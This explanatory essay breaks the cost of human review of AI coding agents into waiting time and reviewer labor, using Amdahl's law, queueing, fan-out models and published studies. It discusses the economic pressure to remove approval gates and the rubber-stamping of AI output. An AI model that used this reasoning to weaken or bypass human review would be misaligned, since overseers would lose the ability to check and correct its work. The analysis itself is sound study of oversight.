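# Waiting time and reviewer hours: the two costs of human review in AI agent workflows

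## What a review step costs in time and in labor

Human review of AI agents means having a person check an AI system's work before it takes effect or soon after. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little or no human input along the way. It might fix a bug in a company's software or prepare a payment for a bank. Organizations keep people in these workflows because agents make mistakes and somebody has to answer for the result. Review delays the task and takes up working time that the reviewer could have spent on something else. A review that "takes long" may mean either, but the delay is a matter of clock time and the reviewer's work is a matter of wages, and a workflow can have a lot of one and very little of the other.

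Most of the measurements come from software development, where the tools stamp a time on every event. Developers there work with pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change, submitted for review before anyone merges it into the shared code. (Engineers at Meta call the same thing a "diff".)

### From assigned task to verdict

GitHub's Copilot coding agent shows the usual order of events. According to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks*, a developer assigns the agent an issue, a short written description of a bug or a wanted feature. The agent acknowledges the issue with an emoji, creates its own branch of the code, opens a draft pull request and starts to work. Along the way, it pushes its edits to the branch and updates the pull request with status messages. When it finishes, it posts a notice and requests the developer's review.

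The change then stops at an approval gate, a point in a workflow that work may not pass until a reviewer accepts it. The reviewer opens the change, reads it, perhaps runs it, and then accepts it, rejects it, or asks for revisions. If the reviewer asks for revisions, the agent makes them and the change comes back for review. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that in a repository that requires approvals, the approval of the developer who asked for the work does not count toward the required number, so another reviewer has to approve it. A task that one person delegated in a minute therefore takes a second person's working time too.

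By default, GitHub does not run its automated workflows, including the tests, on the agent's changes until a person presses a button, because those workflows may have access to tokens and other secrets. A half-hour task can therefore wait for a person twice, once before the tests and again before the merge.

Approval gates also exist outside programming. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists approval latency, along with the rates at which reviewers edit and reject proposals, as evidence a firm should have if it says that people approve what its agent does. A very short delay can be a sign that people approve as a formality, which would make the agent more autonomous than the firm claims.

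### The parts of the delay

Approval latency is the clock time from submitting work for review to receiving a verdict. It includes queue wait (also called pickup time in code review), when nobody is looking at the work, and active review time, when a reviewer is reading, testing or commenting. If the reviewer asks for revisions, another round begins, with its own queue wait and active review time. Reviewer hours measure the labor of review as the total time people spend working on it, however long the verdict takes.

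Suppose an agent works on a change for 30 minutes, and a reviewer who costs the company $100 an hour gives a verdict 4 hours after submission, having spent 15 minutes of that time reading. The task takes four and a half hours from assignment to verdict. The agent's work makes up 11% of that time, the reading about 6%, and the queue wait of 3 hours 45 minutes the remaining 83%. The labor cost is $25 for the quarter hour of reading, and it would be the same whether the reviewer opened the change after one minute or the next day.

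Written out for any number of rounds:

- approval latency = the sum, over all rounds, of queue wait + active review time + time for revisions
- labor cost = hourly cost × the sum, over all rounds, of active review time × number of reviewers

Queue wait counts only toward the first sum, the delay. If two people read the change during the same 15 minutes, the delay stays at 4 hours but the labor cost, the second sum, rises to $50. Some reviews do involve more than one person. The code review chapter in Google's book on software engineering describes three approvals that a change needs there (one for correctness, one from the owner of that part of the code, and one for style in the programming language), though in most reviews one person gives all three.

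Further rounds raise both costs. In the example, a second round on the same terms would bring the total to a little over 8 hours and $50 in labor. It is less clear how often agents' work needs extra rounds. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at one software company and found no difference in rounds when they compared changes by the same author in the same month and controlled for size. Even an 11.8% increase in rounds would raise the average labor cost in the example only from $25 to about $28.

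The 4-hour delay is realistic, at least for changes that someone reviews. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in open-source projects. The median time from opening to review was 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews and 13.5 hours in the later half. But in the data behind *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), 57.7% of the merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes of their creation, while those that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours.

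### High delay with little labor, and the reverse

An agent submits a one-line change at six in the evening, after the reviewer has gone home. The reviewer opens it at nine the next morning and takes a minute to see that it is right. Another agent submits a 2,000-line change while the reviewer is free, so the reviewer starts at once and reads for three hours.

| Case | Queue wait | Active review time | Approval latency | Labor cost |
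|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 30-minute task | 3 h 45 min | 15 min | 4 h | $25 |
| One-line change, overnight | 15 h | 1 min | 15 h 1 min | $1.67 |
| Long change, read at once | none | 3 h | 3 h | $300 |

The long change takes 180 times as much labor as the one-line change but arrives in a fifth of the time. A manager who wanted to save money but looked only at delay would focus on the one-line change, even though the long change costs more.

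The two costs can also move in opposite directions for the same people. In Yu and colleagues' data, the delay more than tripled while reviewers' comments on the code fell by 22%, from about 1.0 to 0.8 per review, as they gained experience. This pattern suggests that work waited longer and reviewers read less of it. However, comments are only a rough measure of attention, and a growing backlog or a change in when agents submit work could explain the longer delay.

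Meta (2022) measured both waiting time and reviewer time, which is unusual. Its "Time In Review" is the total time a change spends waiting on reviewers, over all rounds, and its "Eyeball Time" is the total time reviewers spend looking at the change. The company tried to reduce Time In Review and tracked Eyeball Time to make sure it did not fall, since a drop would mean that reviewers had begun approving changes without reading them. Most published figures are less precise. For instance, the "review lead" of He and colleagues runs from the first human review until the change is merged or closed. It includes any waiting in between, so multiplying it by a wage would not give the labor cost of review.

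Waiting time and reviewer hours are not entirely separate. The $25 figure assumes that starting promptly takes no extra reviewer time. Google's *Speed of Code Reviews* sets one business day as the longest acceptable response time, but tells engineers not to interrupt focused work to review, because getting back into that work can take a long time, and the interruption then hurts the team more than the author's wait does. An organization that insists on answers within minutes may shorten the wait but use more reviewer hours.

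### When the delay holds something up

Four hours of delay can be a serious loss or no loss at all, depending on what has to wait. One thing that matters is the kind of gate. Blocking review must finish before the work takes effect or the agent goes on. After-the-fact review happens once the work has taken effect, and the reviewer corrects or reverses it if there is a fault. Open-source projects have had names for the two policies for many years. In the Apache Software Foundation's *ASF Glossary*, "Review-Then-Commit" requires consensus approval before a change enters the code, which means at least three binding votes in favor and no veto, while "Commit-Then-Review" lets developers make changes at will, subject to a later veto that forces a reversal. The glossary recommends the looser policy for rapid prototyping and warns that it may let more bugs through. Google chose the blocking kind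 for nearly all its code and concedes that this slows the introduction of new code. At Meta, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe a mixture: an automated system checks changes by human authors, and the author of a change that passes can ship it immediately, with a human review to follow. (If the change also passes stricter checks, the later review falls away.)

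In the example, reviewing the change after the fact lets it take effect in 30 minutes instead of four and a half hours. Someone still spends 15 minutes reading it, at a cost of $25, so the labor is unchanged. An organization that objected only to the delay could stop there. Dropping the review altogether would then save only the reviewer's labor.

It also matters who is waiting. In synchronous work, the person who assigned the task, or the agent itself, waits for the review before continuing. In asynchronous work, the person does not wait, and agents go on with other tasks while one awaits approval. With Copilot's coding agent, which GitHub presented as its first asynchronous one, a developer assigns an issue, lets the agent work, and reviews the output later. Review may still block the merge as much as before, but the agent can work on something else in the meantime.

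An agent that keeps working while it waits for review can increase its throughput (tasks finished per day) without reducing latency (the time each task takes). If a change takes 30 minutes to produce and then waits 4 hours for review, an agent that sits idle during the wait needs four and a half hours per task and completes fewer than two in an eight-hour day. An agent that starts the next task after each submission produces sixteen changes a day, a ninefold increase in throughput, but each change still waits 4 hours for review.

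The amount of reading rises ninefold with it. Sixteen changes at 15 minutes each take 4 hours of a reviewer's day and cost $400 in wages. Utilization, the share of available reviewer time spent on review, is then 50% for one reviewer with no other duties. A second agent raises it to 100%. With a third, the agents submit 48 changes a day and the reviewer can read only 32, so the backlog grows by 16 a day and the delay grows past 4 hours. Queueing formulas predict long delays well before full utilization. Something similar happened at the company that He and colleagues studied, where the volume of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level between early 2025 and April 2026. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

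Even when work is asynchronous, some delays hold up the whole project because tasks depend on one another. The critical path is the longest chain of dependent steps, and it sets the shortest time in which a project can finish. *Pay for the Fault, Not the Flow* (2026) computes the latency of multi-agent workflows this way, using the length of the critical path rather than the sum of all the steps when steps can run in parallel. Suppose a project consists of three changes like the one in the example, where the second builds on the first and the third is independent. The first two take nine hours, one after the other, so the third could wait another four and a half hours in the queue without delaying the project.

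### Which cost makes people want to remove the gate

To compare the two costs, an organization needs a price for an hour of delay, and the available cost models do not supply one. *ACEM* (El-Ramly, 2026) proposes estimating the cost of agent-written software as the sum of AI model usage, human oversight (review, approval, correction and rework) and infrastructure. It omits waiting time and does not yet have calibrated constants. The formula in *Pay for the Fault, Not the Flow* includes latency but omits human review. It adds the agents' unreliability, the latency multiplied by an adjustable weight, and a penalty for each new agent.

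In the example, the delay costs as much as the reviewer's time if each hour of delay costs $6.25, because the 4-hour wait then costs $25. If a developer on the reviewer's pay sat idle for all 4 hours, the delay would cost $400, sixteen times the cost of the reading. If nobody waits and nothing depends on the change, the delay costs close to nothing and the total is about $25. Real cases fall between these two, and people who argue about human review often seem to have different cases in mind.

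Vendors are already making human approval optional. GitHub lets administrators remove the requirement that a person press a button before tests run, saying that this step slows down the feedback loop (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). It also lets an AI reviewer's approval count toward the number a repository requires, although this setting is off by default (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). Do people want such settings to reduce waiting time or to save reviewer hours, and does the answer change when many agents run in parallel and nobody is waiting for any one of them?

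One view is that organizations drop the review step because of delay, since agents finish in minutes and people take hours to answer. Supporters usually cite Amdahl's law, which says that the slowest part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. A second view is that the pressure comes from reviewer hours, because an agent can do other work while it waits, but a paid person still has to read each change it submits. A third view is that both costs result from a shortage of reviewers. When there are too few for the volume of work, the queue grows and the reviewers run out of time at the same time.

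## The view that delay drives the removal of review

In the example of the 30-minute task, review adds four hours. People who blame delay for the removal of review start from this imbalance. They argue that once an agent is fast, a company gains almost nothing by making it faster compared with what it would gain by not waiting for a person.

### Amdahl's law and a single task

The argument borrows a rule from computer design. The work that has to happen in sequence limits how much extra processors can speed up a job. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, made this point in response to the many engineers in the 1960s who expected faster computers to come from connecting processors to share a job. Housekeeping such as managing data took up about 40% of the instructions that computers executed, and extra processors could not help with it. Even if designers reduced this housekeeping considerably, a machine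 with any number of processors could work at most five to seven times as fast as a sequential one.

Amdahl's paper has no equations. Later writers put the rule into a formula:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Here f is the share of the original time taken by the step that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that step becomes.

The agent's 30 minutes are one ninth of the 4.5 hours, so f = 1/9. If a company pays for a model that makes the agent twice as fast (s = 2), the speedup is 1 / (8/9 + 1/18), or about 1.06, which cuts the task by 15 minutes to 4.25 hours. Even an agent that worked instantly would leave the 4 hours of review, for a speedup of 1.125. Removing the review gate takes one change in the repository settings and cuts the task from 4.5 hours to 30 minutes, which makes it nine times faster.

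Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, does the same calculation for AI-written chip designs. If writing the design takes a fifth of the project's time, a generator 20 times faster makes the project only 1.235 times faster, and no generator can make it more than 1.25 times faster. Wang points out that a faster generator may save no time at all if the output is already waiting when a mandatory review slot arrives. For example, if a reviewer reads all the agents' work at three o'clock, finishing at noon instead of two doesn't get an agent's work reviewed any sooner.

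### Why the gain rises as agents get faster

If an agent works for time A and review takes time R, removing review makes the task (A + R) / A = 1 + R/A times faster. Better agents reduce A, so this speedup grows as long as R stays the same.

| Agent's working time | Total with a 4-hour review | Gain from removing the gate | Tasks the agent could finish during the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 h | 8 h | 2-fold | 1 |
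| 1 h | 5 h | 5-fold | 4 |
| 30 min | 4 h 30 min | 9-fold | 8 |
| 15 min | 4 h 15 min | 17-fold | 16 |
| 5 min | 4 h 5 min | 49-fold | 48 |

The company saves the same four hours in every row, but an upgraded agent could do more work in that time. If the company has more work than it can ever finish, each upgrade therefore increases the amount of work lost to the same wait, provided that the agent sits idle. The review is no more of a burden after an upgrade if the company has only a fixed list of ten tasks.

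The table also assumes that tasks stay the same size as agents speed up, but in practice people give better agents bigger jobs. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the length of the tasks that models can reliably complete, measured by how long a person would need, has been doubling roughly every four months. If an agent works for 16 hours before it submits anything, a 4-hour review is a fifth of the total time, and dropping it makes the whole process only 1.25 times as fast. The gain would be somewhat larger if the bigger job needed a longer review. So the ratio rises only if agents speed up by more than their assignments grow.

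### Gwern's argument from competition

The essayist Gwern bases a prediction on this arithmetic in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The essay responds to a safety proposal to build only "tool AIs", which give information and advice, and to have people approve and carry out every action. Gwern thinks this arrangement is unstable, partly because systems that act for themselves will also become more intelligent, and partly for economic reasons.

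If a person accounts for half the delay in a process, speeding up the rest can at most double its speed (Gwern's example is high-frequency trading). As the AI improves, the gain from replacing that person grows. Eventually an AI that is worse in many respects may still be the better choice if it is sufficiently faster or cheaper. Competition between companies and between armies then drives the change, since a lack of agency "will be penalized in competitive scenarios". On this account, a company may drop reviewers it values because a rival already has. Gwern grants that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the change, but expects the pressure to remain.

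Gwern writes that eliminating a step that takes 10% of the time raises output by at most 10%. The exact figure is 11%, because a process that needs 90% of the time gets through 1/0.9 = 1.11 times as much work. This error is minor at 10% but very large when the step takes most of the time. In the example, review takes 89% of the time, and removing it raises output by 800%.

Gwern's phrase "time or resources", in the same sentence, is more misleading, because it implies that a step which takes 10% of one also takes 10% of the other. Suppose that an agent's run takes 30 minutes and costs $5 in computing. For the one-line change that waited overnight, review then makes up 97% of the time but only 25% of the money, and dropping it would make the change 31 times faster and save $1.67. For the 2,000-line change that a reviewer read at once, review makes up 86% of the time and 98% of the money, and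 dropping it would make the change seven times faster and save $300. A company might well want to drop both reviews, the first mainly to save time and the second mainly to save money.

Some of Gwern's other evidence has little to do with delay. According to the essay, the US Air Force struggles to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, which is a shortage of labor. In chess contests where people and programs play as teams, the human partners eventually did more harm than good, through errors as basic as clicking on the wrong move, which answering instantly would not have prevented.

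The claim about competition is strongest where being second is worth nothing, as in trading. When a bug fix arrives four hours late, users usually have the bug for four more hours. That can be serious, but it seems unlikely to put a software company out of business, and a competitor that ships more faults may be hurt by them too. How much keeping a human in the loop hurts a company's ability to compete varies by industry, and the essay does not try to measure it.

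### Apollo Research on bottlenecks in AI research

The most recent version of the argument concerns the companies that build the agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, uses "handoff" to mean the gradual delegation of AI research to agents inside these companies. This includes doing the research, reviewing it and making decisions such as whether to deploy a model. Pistillo and colleagues consider handoff dangerous but expect it to happen.

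They reason that a research process can run only as fast as its slowest stage. When agents do most of the work, the steps people still do become the bottlenecks. Each further step handed to agents then gives a greater speedup than the last, and holding back becomes a greater disadvantage. The disadvantage is greatest in a race, because a company whose models help build their successors might turn an early lead into a permanent one.

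In a project with five stages that each take a person eight hours, handing the first stage to agents that finish it in almost no time cuts the total from 40 hours to 32, a 1.25-fold speedup. Handing over the second, third and fourth stages gives further speedups of 1.33, 1.5 and 2. The last human stage then takes up almost all of the remaining time, so the speedup from removing it is limited only by how fast the agents are. If that stage is review, the pressure to remove it is greater than it was for any earlier stage, even though review still takes eight hours.

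This pattern depends on the stages being similar in length. If a company first automates a 30-hour stage of a 40-hour project, the project becomes four times faster. Automating a two-hour stage next makes the remaining work only 1.25 times faster. "Greater than the last" is therefore a tendency, and companies that start with their slowest stage may see the opposite for a while.

Amdahl's law limits the gain from removing human review, just as it limits the gain from faster agents, because other delays remain. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) names computing power as a constraint that may grow more important as others fade. If every half-hour task also had to wait four hours for computing time, removing the human review would cut the total from 8.5 hours to 4.5, a 1.9-fold gain instead of a ninefold one.

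It is also unclear whether the bottlenecks in these companies are caused by delay. As evidence of delay, Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. But the source of that figure, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), describes the bottleneck as human attention. Statements from Anthropic and OpenAI also concern how much work reviewers and researchers can get through. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law and reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck, which it says happens when people cannot review code as quickly as Claude generates it. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

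The word "bottleneck" can mean a step where each item spends a long time or a step that only so many items can pass through per day. Amdahl's formula deals with the first kind. Pistillo and colleagues do give one example that fits this kind well. Long review times may push companies to let agents respond directly when a monitoring system raises an alarm, for instance by shutting down a job, because the misbehaving agent carries on until somebody steps in.

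### A stream of independent tasks

Amdahl's law describes a single job of fixed size, and for such a job it applies to AI agents too. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) timed teams of language models as the number of agents grew. Tasks whose steps depended heavily on one another gained almost nothing from extra agents, and even highly parallel tasks sped up less than the law allows.

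But people rarely keep the job the same size when they get more computing power. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, made this objection with results from Sandia National Laboratories. Three physics simulations there ran between 1,016 and 1,021 times faster on 1,024 processors. Their serial share was 0.4% to 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of roughly 110 to 200. The explanation is that the researchers had used the extra processors to run larger simulations in about the same time. The parallel work grew with the machine, while serial parts such as loading the program did not. Gustafson therefore proposed holding the run time fixed and counting how much more work gets done:

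scaled speedup = s′ + p′ × N

Here N is the number of processors, and s′ and p′ are the serial and parallel shares of the time on the parallel machine. With a serial share of 1%, the user loses only about 1% of the possible gain.

The agent that submits sixteen unrelated changes a day without waiting for verdicts is in a similar position. With one reviewer who has no other duties, the options compare as follows:

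| Change to the workflow | One task, from assignment to verdict | Independent tasks finished per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 h | 16 |
| Agent twice as fast | 4.25 h (6% faster) | 32 (twice as many) |
| Gate removed | 0.5 h (nine times faster) | 16 (no change) |

The two columns give opposite advice. For a single task, the faster agent is nearly worthless and the gate is everything. For the stream, the faster agent doubles the output and removing the gate adds nothing to it, although each change still takes effect four hours sooner without the gate. (At 32 changes a day the reviewer has no slack left, so in practice the wait would lengthen.)

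Amdahl's law is thus not a reason to remove the review gate when the tasks are independent and the company cares about how many it finishes. The law applies in full when each task needs the approved result of the one before. A chain of ten such tasks takes 45 hours with the gate and 5 hours without it.

Gustafson's solution also works for only part of the delay. Queue wait is like the time a program takes to load, because many changes can wait at once and the wait does not grow with their number while the reviewer has time to spare. Reading time does grow with the number of changes, and overlapping them does not reduce it.

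### The same sum with reading alone

Most of the ninefold gain comes from eliminating the 3 hours 45 minutes that the change waits for a reviewer. If a reviewer started at once, the task would take 45 minutes, with 30 for the agent and 15 for the review. That would make it six times faster without giving up human review. From there, removing review would make the task another 1.5 times faster, as would doubling the agent's speed.

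Faster agents would bring some of the pressure back. Even with no queue, a 15-minute review makes a 5-minute task take four times as long and a 1-minute task sixteen times as long. For half-hour tasks, the argument that delay drives the removal of review still depends on a queue, and companies have some control over queues. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) presents a theoretical model of people directing agents. In the model, if the team is the optimal size, the time to finish a job grows only with the square root of the job's size, while total human effort grows in proportion to the size. A job four times as big takes twice as long and four times the effort. An organization can shorten the wait by putting more people on review, but that doesn't reduce the amount they have to read.

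## The view that reviewer hours drive the removal of review

On the second view, companies drop review because of the cost of paying those extra reviewers. That cost would remain even if a reviewer picked up every change within seconds, or if nobody minded waiting a week.

### The ceiling on reviewed work

A team cannot review more work in a day than its reviewers have time to read:

reviewed changes per day ≤ total reviewer hours per day / active review time per change

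Active review time here covers all rounds and everyone who reads the change. The formula does not include the number of agents or how long anyone is willing to wait. The reviewer in the example can review at most 32 changes a day, whether two agents or two hundred submit them.

Four agents that never idle, each finishing a change every 30 minutes, produce eight changes an hour. Reading an hour's changes takes two hours, so the company needs two full-time reviewers, or six if the agents also run through the night. With only one reviewer, the backlog after four working weeks is 640 changes, or 160 hours of reading, and extending the deadline does not reduce it.

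One reviewer can keep up with 30/15 = 2 such agents. If a better model halves the agent's time and the reading time stays the same, the reviewer can keep up with only one. The company has then paid for a faster agent but gets no additional reviewed work.

The example may even be generous. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) simulates software teams that mix developers and agents, and collects estimates of how fast each works. An agent needs about 13 minutes to write a typical feature of 107 lines. A person would need 32 to 48 minutes to review the same feature at the reading pace found in a 2006 study of code review. At those rates, one agent working continuously would occupy between two and four reviewers.

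The ceiling applies only to reviewed work. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each change can get through 96 a day, though these reviews are probably less thorough. Other changes are merged unread. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites research in which many AI-generated pull requests received no review.

### The price of writing a change and the price of reading it

Agent-written changes are now cheap. Herbold assumes that a feature costs $2.28, $3.80 or $7.60 in tokens (the units of text AI companies bill for), depending on the model. *JevCoder* (2026) estimates $4.15 per code-repair task at October 2026 prices, or $3.07 with the guidance method it proposes.

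Small repairs cost less. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted defects in 25 pull requests and had agents repair them. The average attempt cost $0.06 with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-sized model, and $0.91 with the larger Claude Fable 5.1. The agents could not compile the code or run tests, which kept costs down. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026) reports about $0.38 per merged pull request for a system that runs on flat-rate subscriptions, although its monthly figures (about $350 for 600 or more merges) imply only that the cost was at most about $0.58.

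Reading still costs $25 in the running example. The table compares that with a range of machine costs. The first row is hypothetical, and the others use Herbold's and Wynter's prices.

| Agent's cost per change | Total with review | Share that goes to reading | Without review, the change is |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | $50 | 50% | 2 times cheaper |
| $7.60 | $32.60 | 77% | 4 times cheaper |
| $3.80 | $28.80 | 87% | 8 times cheaper |
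| $0.91 | $25.91 | 96% | 28 times cheaper |
| $0.06 | $25.06 | 99.8% | 418 times cheaper |

Amdahl's law applies to dollars here as it did to hours. When the AI costs $3.80 a change, a company that negotiates half off its AI bill saves $1.90 a change, while one that drops review saves $25. Review costs $25 in every row of the table, so its share of the total grows as the other costs fall.

It may also be too low. At Herbold's salaries and reading times, one feature costs about $38 for a junior developer to read or $64 for a senior one, and at most $7.60 to write.

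Failed attempts make the imbalance worse, because a reviewer has to read those too. In Wynter's experiment, Fable on its own produced a repair that compiled and kept the feature in 45% of runs. If reviewing each attempt costs $25, each good repair costs about $2 in computing and $56 in review. With reports from a checker that Wynter's company sells, the cheaper Sonnet succeeded in 90% of runs at $0.17 an attempt, which would cut the review cost to $28 per good repair. At these prices, it is worth buying much more computing to save a reviewer a few minutes.

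Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make the same point more generally in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, which models two costs. The cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and falls much less. As the gap widens, using unverified work becomes "privately rational", because the company keeps the gain and other people bear much of the risk. They note that the first AI products to catch on, such as chat and image generators, produced output people could check in seconds. The model is theoretical, so it cannot show how fast the gap is growing in any real company.

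But the wage bill alone doesn't easily explain the removal of review. Herbold puts the cost of a major bug that reaches users at $25,000, even for a simple web application. At $25 each, reviews pay for themselves if they catch one such bug in a thousand changes. In Herbold's simulations, escaped bugs are the largest cost, ahead of labor, and the cheapest teams spend 61% of their agent budget on finding bugs. So a company that drops human review to save wages must think that reviewers catch very little or that an AI reviewer would catch the same things, unless it isn't counting the bugs.

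### How many robots one person can supervise

Olsen and Goodrich worked on a version of this problem in robotics two decades ago. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, they wanted to estimate fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once. Fan-out depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time, which is how long the person needs to get it going again. They prefer the term "interaction effort" to "interaction time" because much of the work happens in the operator's head.

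fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

An agent that works for 30 minutes and then needs 15 minutes of review has a fan-out of 30/15 + 1 = 3. This is one more than the two agents per reviewer above because, in the formula, a robot stands still while the person deals with it. Three agents that stop during review produce four changes an hour in total, as do two agents that never stop, and four an hour is the most the reviewer can handle.

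A high fan-out therefore does not guarantee high output. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing the robot down lengthens neglect time. An agent that took an hour per change would have a fan-out of 5, but the reviewer would still get through four changes an hour.

The formula also overestimates how many robots one person can manage. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, split interaction time into choosing which robot to attend to, recalling what it was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. They expected choosing and recalling to take longer as robots were added. They also found that people stepped in earlier than necessary, often because they did not trust the robot.

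Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a machine spends waiting for its operator:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each agent in the example waits 15 minutes for attention, fan-out drops from 3 to 30/(15 + 15) + 1 = 2. Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting in an experiment where 12 people each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defenses, with one of four levels of automation. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds when they queued behind another drone and 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed that they needed something. Including these waits reduced the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%. The reduction was smallest at the highest level of automation, where drones armed and fired unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. The percentages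 are rough because only three people worked at each level, but unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting under both light and heavy workloads.

Cummings and Mitchell also cite earlier studies in which operators performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. If code reviewers are similar, the four agents need nearly three reviewers instead of two.

Developers who run several coding agents at once have much the same trouble as the drone operators. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 of them. Most ran two to four agents at a time, and they lost track of which session was doing what or missed that an agent had stalled. In a trial with 16 developers, a planning tool and dashboard raised the peak number of agents in use from 2.3 to 3.3 and the rate of finished tasks by 63%, but did not significantly improve the developers' sense of control.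 A developer can know that an agent has finished without knowing whether its work is right.

Coding agents differ from robots in a way that supports the view that reviewer hours are the problem. A neglected drone may fly into danger, but a finished code change can usually sit overnight while the agent starts on another. Waiting therefore mostly stops mattering for asynchronous agents, but reviewers still have to spend time reading the changes.

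The other difference is that an operator steers a robot without inspecting everything it has done, whereas a reviewer reads the work. More autonomy raises a robot's fan-out, but it may not raise a coding agent's. An agent that works alone for two hours instead of 30 minutes may submit four times as much code. If that code takes an hour to read instead of 15 minutes, the agent's fan-out is still 3. In Herbold's model, monitoring each agent takes 2.5 hours a week, so one developer can oversee roughly 16 to 27 agents, but only because AI reviewers read the code. Even so, the cheapest teams in the model usually spend more on developers than on agents.

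### Ronacher's essay and the option of slowing down

Most programmers who hold the reviewer-hours view came to it after receiving more pull requests than they could review. Probably the best-known statement of the view is *The Final Bottleneck*, by the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026). Ronacher recalls that writing code used to take longer than reviewing it, even when reviews sat in queues, and says that agents have reversed this. Ronacher writes: "If input grows faster than throughput, you have an accumulating failure." The essay's example is OpenClaw, an open-source AI project with more than 2,500 open pull requests. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take one full-time reviewer nearly four months, by which time many would be too out of date to merge.

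OpenAI describes human attention as its scarce resource, and the load on each reviewer roughly doubled at the firm that He and colleagues studied.

Ronacher's first answer is to limit incoming contributions. Pi, the framework that OpenClaw uses to run its agents, automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers do not already trust. Willison (2026) reports that the database project SQLite goes further and refuses agent-written code. Its developers will look at a concise outside contribution, but only as a proof of concept before rewriting the change themselves.

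A company with four agents and one reviewer could throttle its output by switching off two of the agents. It would still get as many changes reviewed, and at $3.80 a change it would save about $120 a day. Mario Zechner, Pi's creator, also argues for slowing down, in a passage Willison quotes, because a person can only put so many mistakes into a codebase in a day and a fleet of agents has no such limit.

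But open-source maintainers can turn strangers away more easily than a company can turn down features it has promised to customers. Ronacher doubts that throttling will hold if agents keep getting faster, and describes without enthusiasm an alternative in which machines review what machines write and people rubber-stamp it in the morning. The obstacle is that as long as a person is accountable for the software, a person has to understand it, and that takes hours that no agent can supply. Ronacher does not know how this will end. The essay supports the view that reviewer hours drive the removal of review, but it does not argue for removing it.

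*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) proposes that AI reviewers approve routine changes and that people review only high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. The proposal rests partly on reviewer hours. Monperrus argues that developers at large organizations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and that this capacity does not grow with the agents' output. In this account, reviewers under pressure approve whatever looks plausible, so the company pays for an assurance that it doesn't get. Monperrus also objects to the days that changes spend waiting. This is a position paper and reports no new experiment.

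### Why not hire more reviewers?

A company that is short of reviewer hours can buy more. Two reviewers for four agents cost $1,600 a day, on top of about $240 for the agents at $3.80 a change. If each change brings in $100, the company takes in $6,400 a day and should clearly hire the second reviewer. If each brings in $10, review costs more than the change is worth. Agents make it cheap to attempt many $10 changes, and for those the reviewers' wages are a reason to skip the review or the change itself.

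Hiring more reviewers also doesn't lower the cost per change. A company that goes from four agents to a hundred needs fifty reviewers and still pays $25 per change.

The cost of review also depends on the reviewer's experience. In Herbold's figures, a junior developer reviews a feature for less money than a senior one, assuming that both catch 80% of the bugs. For proposals to change a system's architecture, Herbold assumes that a junior needs eight hours and a senior two, so the junior's review costs about $385 and the senior's $240. A company therefore wants experienced people for harder work, but Catalini and colleagues expect them to become scarcer, because people gain expertise by doing routine work and agents are taking that work over. They call this the "Missing Junior Loop". If their prediction comes true, the shortage will develop slowly, since today's experts will be around for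 years.

Familiarity with the system is a more immediate limit. A developer who writes code by hand already knows the context, as a post on threedots.tech observes, while someone reviewing an agent's code has to rebuild it. A new hire has to build it from nothing and will ask the existing reviewers for help. If they spend an hour a day helping, they review four fewer changes that day. Hiring may therefore reduce the team's review capacity for the first weeks.

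## The view that scarce reviewers cause both costs

A company that is short of reviewers can either accept longer waits or spend more on wages, because each new reviewer shortens the queue and adds to the wage bill. People who hold the third view think this link between the two costs explains more than either cost does on its own.

The idea is older than coding agents. *From Project to Process Management*, published in *Management Science*, treats engineers as workstations and projects as jobs that queue for them. The product-development consultant Donald Reinertsen told Lean Magazine that 98% of product developers do not know how big their queues are. In *The optimal number of unreviewed PRs is not zero*, Begeman (2026) applies Reinertsen's thinking to AI-written code, imagining a team that can review ten changes a day. The team used to receive seven changes a day, and with AI it receives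 nine and a half. This 36% increase in arrivals raises the time from submission to verdict sixfold, from a third of a day to two days.

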